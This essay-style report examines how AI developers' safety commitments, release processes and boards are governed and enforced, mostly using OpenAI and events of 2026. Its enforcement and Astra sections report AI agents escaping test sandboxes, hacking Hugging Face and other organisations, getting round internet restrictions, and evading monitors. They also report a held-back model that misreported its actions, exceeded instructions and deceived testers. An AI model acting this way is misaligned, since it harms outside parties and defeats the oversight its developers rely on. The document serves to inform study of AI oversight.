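President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The leaders of several other large technology companies, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

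The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. It gives an internal team the authority to check that the monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, as Mascellino describes.

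The accord's design is sensible and, for a two-page document, unusually specific about who should report to whom. A safety researcher at Meta or xAI can now point to a promise, signed by the chief executive, that an internal team will have the power to check the company's safeguards. But the accord doesn't define "power" or give the team the right to stop a release. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't set a single testing method or a common auditor. Each company can therefore pick an auditor whose methods suit it.

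The reports go no further than the company's own board. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage suggesting that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Until the steps are codified, a breach could go unnoticed outside the company unless the auditor or an employee made it public.

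The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign.

Companies choose which of these texts to sign. Meta signed the White House accord but neither the EU Code nor the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed the Code and the Paris Call but not the accord. This fits Downs and colleagues' point about easy treaties, though a signature can also reflect politics or timing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, so their compliance staff have more promises to invoke and more documents to keep consistent than their counterparts elsewhere.

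| Text | Internal role | Resources or independence | Reports to outsiders | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | "Trust and safety teams", in general terms | A promise to empower them | Public reports on models; shared risk information | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Company must assign roles; none named | "Sufficient resources" | Published framework; more detail for governments as appropriate | None |
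| Chinese industry commitments (2024) | Safety team or similar structure | No guarantee | Some public disclosure | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Board committee, monitoring executive, head of audit | "Appropriate" resources; monitor may not run research or products | Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
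| California's SB 53 | Company describes its own governance | No guarantee | Public framework; risk summaries and incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Left largely to the company | No guarantee | Public framework; incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord (2026) | Checking team and board committee | Independent committee and outside auditor | None to government; the auditor reports to the board | None |
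| Paris Call (2026) | None reported | None reported | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

### Has anyone enforced them?

As of early December 2026, the AI Act's duties and SB 53 are both in force. The Commission has started to use its powers but has not fined any developer of general-purpose models.

Developers of new models had to comply with the EU's rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

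The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. More than thirty companies received them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others safety, security and independent evaluation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

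A regulator's request for information can strengthen an insider's position. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and that an inadequate answer may lead the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The lawyer drafting the reply has to ask the safety team what happened. An engineer who thinks the draft is too flattering can object that it exposes the company to a fine, and management will probably take that more seriously than an objection that it is unfair to the public.

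In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent both companies questions and is assessing the replies.

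On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He did not base the case on SB 53's penalties, perhaps partly because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently hurt nobody. The EU Code has no such condition for a serious cybersecurity breach.

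The suit directly challenges OpenAI's internal practices. Bonta blamed the attack on a company culture that he says puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. OpenAI says that he has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

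Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could affect OpenAI's internal organisation more than SB 53 does. The case also gives voluntary promises some legal force, because he argues that the company's public statements about safety were deceptive. A compliance officer who learns that the company is breaking a public promise can now warn of legal risk as well as embarrassment, even if the promise itself carries no penalty.

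### How well do companies keep their commitments?

Three studies have graded developers on their commitments or safety practices, and all of them relied largely on what the companies disclose.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

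A company may score zero on that commitment because it guarded its weights poorly, or because it protected them well but didn't disclose how. The low scores are therefore better evidence of nondisclosure than of broken promises. Wang and colleagues treat the lack of disclosure as a problem in itself and recommend that companies show how they meet their commitments in ways that others can verify. That is reasonable, since an unverifiable promise is of limited use to the public.

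In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the commitments in twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted mostly from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated that a company matching the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, so criteria that no company meets don't fully explain the low scores.

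The largest gap was in governance, the part that deals most directly with insiders. The best existing practices would earn 75% there, while the median score was 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, though three other companies mentioned something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

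These gaps should be among the easier to close. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI, but companies in other industries have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades. AI developers that leave out such posts probably see little need for them or do not want the constraint, though some may have the posts and not mention them.

Stelling and several of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management, and the criteria closely follow an earlier proposal that three of the study's authors helped write. A company with a different approach would score badly even if that approach worked. The study also measures the presence of commitments more than their quality, and scoring involves judgment. The reasoning for all 780 scores is public, though, so a company that feels misjudged can identify exactly where it disagrees.

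The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than written commitments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for governance and accountability ranged from a B for Anthropic to failing grades for four companies, with OpenAI receiving a C.

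Some of the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. They urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. About four months later, Musk signed an accord promising to empower a team that would check the company's safeguards. Outsiders can tell fairly easily whether that pledge has changed anything by checking whether xAI now has such a team.

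The index is not fully neutral, because two of its 37 indicators reward agreement or cooperation with the grader, the Future of Life Institute. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and the other is whether it answered the institute's survey.

### What the scores miss

A company can earn points for describing a risk officer even if that officer has never changed a decision. A high score may therefore reward the symbolic compliance that Edelman warns about.

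Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic by far the highest mark for an executive risk officer. The Future of Life Institute gave it the best governance grade, but also criticised it because the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened its commitment to pause development. The officer may have opposed the change and lost, or may have supported it for good reasons. Neither score shows which happened, and the two possibilities would lead to quite different conclusions about the officer's influence.

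The mismatch can be sharper when a company scores well and something then goes wrong. OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study and led the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment category, partly because of its broad range of tests. In July 2026, its models escaped from one of its test environments. The scores may still have been accurate, because a company can run many good tests in a badly secured environment. But outsiders would have learned little from them about whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the weakness, or what happened to them if they spoke up.

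Public documents can also make insiders look weaker than they are. A respected researcher may be able to delay a launch by telling the chief executive that the results look wrong, even though no policy gives them that right. Under the EU Code, a company can give its framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary, or sometimes nothing. Mistral signed the Code, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade, partly for not publishing a full framework. Mistral may or may not have sent the AI Office something much better than the public has seen.

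A company's whistleblowing practice can differ widely from its written policy. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's written policy reasonable, but concluded that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. The reviewers could reach that conclusion only because the dispute had become public, whereas most disagreements about safety inside a company stay private.

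An evaluator could measure influence more closely by following Parker and looking at how managers responded to objections. Counting objections would mislead, since a safety team might object rarely because it has no hope of winning or because product teams already take its advice. The Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and produce that information on request, so the AI Office can compare what a safety team recommended with what the company did.

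## How does a safety finding reach a release decision?

To compare a safety team's advice with what its company did, a regulator needs to know who gives the advice, who can reject it and what each of them has to write down. OpenAI sets this out in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May, leaves the older document in place and refers readers to it for details of how the company approves a release.

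### From test to launch at OpenAI

The process starts with deciding whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do (even if only employees will use it), and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. The Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases. A model outside the framework needs none of the reports that follow, so a lenient ruling can let it skip the rest of the process. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model, although it was advertising the model as a significant improvement on its flagship.

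When the framework applies, staff run automated tests to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using the tools and settings that bring out its best performance. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, the group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or an assessment by outside experts.

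A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. Staff therefore write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After the report, the advisory group can ask for more evidence or recommend release, a narrower release, or stronger safeguards.

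The test under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document mostly leaves out how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". That is fair, although a precise figure might be spurious for risks that nobody knows how to measure. The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its members make allowances for the launch before any executive reads their advice.

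A competitor's release can also affect the assessment. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust when it makes a similar argument, whereas OpenAI relies mainly on publicity.

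The advisory group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. Leaders can also decide without hearing from the group, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster" a launch. Leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, and decide whether to reappoint them. A member who often recommends delay therefore needs the goodwill of the leaders whose launches would be delayed.

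| Step | Who decides | Who can overrule | What OpenAI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework apply? | Advisory group, in unclear cases | Unclear: the group's ruling is final, but leaders can act without it | The group's decision and reasoning |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Advisory group | Leadership, then the board | Capabilities Report; the group's reasoning |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Advisory group recommends | Leadership, then the board | Safeguards Report; the group's reasoning |
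| Should the company release it? | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Why the remaining risk is acceptable; a public account of tests and reasoning |

OpenAI has to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. But neither of its frameworks requires leaders to record why they rejected a particular piece of advice, or to tell the board that they did, so the board would have to ask.

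Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and compare it with what the company released. This may be hard in practice, because someone who does not know what the company promised is unlikely to ask for the right summary. A former employee told Obsolete, speaking of the period before the 2025 revision, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### Who decides at other developers

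Anthropic's route is shorter. Under the policy it revised in February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive share the final say, and the board usually learns of their decision afterwards. The officer can therefore in principle hold up a release that the chief executive wants, which nobody on OpenAI's advisory group can do.

Anthropic's arrangement gives an insider more power than OpenAI's does but may leave less evidence of a disagreement. At OpenAI, an investigator could compare the group's written recommendation with the decision. If Anthropic's chief executive privately persuaded a doubtful officer to approve, the Risk Report might show only that both had approved.

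Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, requires developers to write a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is an argument that the model is safe enough to release, and a governance body must find it adequate. Google has named several internal councils that might review such matters, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still unsure who could stop a launch.

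Meta and Microsoft left release decisions to senior management in the frameworks they published in February 2025. At Meta, specialists from several fields reviewed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Microsoft's staff sent executive officers a recommendation arguing that the model's benefits outweighed its remaining risk, and the officers or their delegates decided. In August 2025, xAI described "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but gave little information about who approves a launch. As at OpenAI, an employee at any of these companies who thinks a model is unsafe has to persuade an executive, but these companies have published less about their procedures than OpenAI has.

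### Rating and pausing Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its process to an unusually serious finding. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model met the threshold. When news reports differ on the rating, they are often referring to different dates.

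The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to respond to a Critical model by halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, it paused the activities on Astra that fell short of its new security controls but continued those that met them. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework.

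This is defensible, because the rating was provisional until September and OpenAI was putting stronger controls in place in the meantime. But it meant the company worked out what a Critical model required when it already had one and was preparing to sell it. The four announcements it published about Astra's safety between 7 August and the release on 3 September describe the safeguards in detail but do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers could not tell whether the people responsible for assessing the safeguards had agreed.

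The rating changed the launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and gave the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The release still came only 27 days after the first public warning. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards, but its leaders can go ahead once they accept those safeguards as sufficient.

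OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite some unwelcome results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which staff read for signs of misbehaviour, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caveat to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The caveat is sensible, but it would have been more useful to customers on the day of the launch.

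OpenAI had already interrupted some training for a separate reason, after two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the work being monitored.

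OpenAI's new monitoring rules gave staff an unusual amount of authority. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the work should stop by default, they do not have to convince an executive that the danger is real.

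On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, they missed the deadline by about two hours. People may hesitate to stop expensive work even when the company has given them written authority to do so.

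OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had retested its defences by attacking them. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the pause with the company's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the 20 September incident. The company's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but it had.

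Staff can enforce an assumption written down in advance much more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", because once the assumption turns out to be false, nobody has to argue about whether the risk is large enough to matter.

### The model OpenAI held back

Three days after that disclosure, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report.

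The model misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. However, it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before finishing a job.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke in support of the decision and described these results as a trade-off. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to go through obstacles put there on purpose. OpenAI planned to find out why the model had got worse and keep refining it.

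This is the clearest public case in which a finding by OpenAI's staff stopped a launch. The company had a finished model and a launch month, and it gave up both after its own tests went badly. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. OpenAI had its head of safety systems explain the delay publicly, which also made it harder to quietly reverse the decision a month later.

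The timing suggests that outside pressure played some part. OpenAI had just disclosed what its agents had done on government websites and paused its training. It also faced questions about one of its experimental models accessing an Australian health database. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently endorsed a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down. The company's annual developer conference was on the Tuesday, the same day AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Another incident after a launch that October would have been very hard to explain.

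Some of the pressure, however, was against caution. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and CBS News quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissing "doomsday narratives" about AI. Pleasing the White House was therefore probably not OpenAI's only aim in holding back a model.

Commercial interest could also explain the decision. Customers who delegate work to an agent want to know what it did, so a model that misreports its actions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the commitment was also small, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. A spokesperson said more models were on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

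It is unclear which commitment OpenAI was keeping. Jain said that the model had missed the company's "bar" for safety and alignment, but did not connect the bar to any provision of the Preparedness Framework. It could plausibly be connected to the framework's requirement that the company make a case that a highly capable model will not cause severe harm on its own. One way to make that case is to show that the model follows instructions and seldom deceives. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, its test results would have undermined that argument. But if the bar is only management's judgement, management can lower it next time without breaking a promise.

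The decision also covered only public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that most of the incidents that year had come from the company's own evaluations and involved no customers. Keeping an unreliable agent from customers does little to reduce any danger it poses to outsiders during internal testing.

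Most likely, safety staff supplied a reason to stop, and circumstances made executives unusually willing to listen. The staff did have influence, since OpenAI would probably have launched in October as planned without the test results. But the episode is much weaker evidence that they could have stopped a model that executives were determined to release. A better test would be a case where OpenAI withheld a model in a quiet month, while a rival's product was already selling well, and where there was a published account of what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

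### Limited releases and rushed tests

Other findings have more often changed when a model was released, or who could use it, than whether it was released. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations because of its hacking ability. That June, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened OpenAI's phased release in September to Anthropic's approach. In 2019, OpenAI described an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous to release, then published it in full nine months later.

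Such a delay can still be very useful because it gives the owners of important software time to repair it before everyone has the tool that can break it. A company also gives up less by delaying a release than by refusing it. Executives can agree to a safety team's request for a two-month delay and a shorter list of customers without abandoning the product, which may be why such requests succeed.

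Anthropic has also paused training, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as the second leading developer to disclose a pause. The attacks that led to the pause happened in tests that deliberately ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and in one case a contractor had misconfigured the test environment so that the model could reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by the start of September. Like OpenAI's summer pause, this one followed an incident that had already affected outsiders, so it shows less about whether staff could have obtained a pause with a warning alone.

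In some cases, the launch schedule seems to have mattered more than the safety process. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given its safety staff about a week to run a new set of tests on GPT-4o, and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had reduced testing time from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices remained rigorous and that such descriptions were not very fair.

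Shorter testing is not always worse. OpenAI argues that it updates its models so often that it needs fast automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check that those tests still work. The GPT-4o case is more troubling because leaders had fixed the release date before anyone had test results. No executive has to reject a recommendation in such a case, because testers given a week will probably find less to object to than testers given three months, and the record will contain no objection from them.

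A company can also skip the review, in which case the reviewers' powers make no difference. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without asking for approval from the board it had set up with OpenAI to review such releases. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024 but later confirmed it.

### Should leaders keep the last word?

There is a good case for the Future of Life Institute's proposal to end leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The group studies the evidence on severe risks more closely than a chief executive can, and a chief executive also has to think about revenue and rivals. A binding recommendation might also help executives who want to be cautious, because they could tell an impatient investor that the decision wasn't theirs to make.

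The main argument for leaving the decision with executives is accountability. A board can dismiss a chief executive who releases a dangerous model, and a court can question them. OpenAI's framework did not name the employees in the advisory group, and it would be hard to hold them responsible in the same way. If the group had a veto, an executive could blame it for approving a model that turned out badly. The EU's Code of Practice also assigns ownership of risks to executives.

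The advisory group also has a narrow remit, which is to look for a few kinds of catastrophe. But releasing a model can prevent harm too, for example by helping defenders find security holes before attackers do. If a committee can block a release and people will blame it only for the disasters it allowed, it has little reason to give those benefits their proper weight.

A veto might also make the group's advice less candid. While its recommendations are only advice, members can write plainly that a model is not ready. If the recommendations were binding, executives would have a strong reason to argue with members before anyone wrote anything down, and to appoint people who rarely object. OpenAI's leaders already choose everyone in the group. If they could no longer overrule it but still appointed its members, they could put pressure on it through appointments and unrecorded arguments, which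 are harder for others to see.

Changing who appoints the members would probably do more good. The board could choose the chair, and leaders could be required to get its consent before removing a member or declining to reappoint one. Leaders could still overrule the group if they sent their written reasons and the group's recommendation to the board's safety committee several days before the release. The chief executive would remain responsible for the decision, and the directors would learn of the dispute in time to act. The drawback would be a short delay, only for launches that the company's own experts had advised against.

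None of this would help much if the deadline were tight. An advisory group that receives its Capabilities Report two days before a launch may have doubts that are too tentative to put in a recommendation, so leaders would have nothing to overrule. OpenAI would also need to promise its testers a minimum period with the finished model and let the advisory group extend it.

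## What can boards and trustees enforce?

At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule the leaders. Directors can also dismiss a chief executive, which no one on the staff can do. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, each director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position as a director, while managers could refuse an engineer who asked for the same documents.

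But directors have much less time than staff, and few could judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. A right to demand documents also helps little if directors don't know a document exists. All these weaknesses mattered in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and had to reverse themselves within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November 2023, the other four removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes the board as saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made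 it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples.

The directors had the legal power to do this, but they also needed staff and investors to accept it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the board's explanation "just didn't sort of suffice" and that he had worried about employees leaving en masse, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. At the time, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, so the employees who were threatening to resign had somewhere to go. Many of them also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company staying intact.

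The board could not find a replacement who would defend its decision. Murati pushed for Altman's return, and after two days the directors replaced her with Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear. Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman returned four days after his removal. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

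OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. Good Morning America reports that the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

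These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing requires it to, and it may handle the dismissal badly. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, told the investigators that "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024).

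### What the witnesses added

More evidence came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in May 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI, Sam Altman*). In an earlier deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors. Much of the material came from Murati, and he had accepted some of it without checking it.

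Murati testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. The directors had relied on two senior insiders who complained about Altman, and both ended up supporting him. Any board that builds a case on confidential help from executives may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, and those sources may change their minds when they see what a dismissal does to the company.

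The review concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). Some of the testimony makes it harder to separate the dismissal from safety concerns. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed releases, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. Directors' loss of trust in a chief executive is also a safety problem if they can't rely on what the executive tells them about safety reviews.

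The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati runs a rival AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but his claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

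### A committee with terms set by two states

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body with 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, some of whom led the teams whose work it was reviewing.

Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay a launch, according to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and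 that the committee would also hear regularly from representatives of the safety and security teams. Hearing from these teams is valuable because company leaders would otherwise choose everything the committee hears.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee without anyone else's approval. That month, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the company's restructuring. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors normally balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. On safety and security issues, however, the agreement with the California Attorney General requires directors to "consider only the Mission", not shareholders' interests. It also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on these issues, and the power to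 require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".

Few outside authorities have set terms for an AI developer's board so directly. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports Kolter as saying that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements did make those powers harder to withdraw, because OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, along with a copy of the contract that creates the approval right. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to announce significant changes in governance. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, promised quarterly monitoring and told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would file a lawsuit if she had to.

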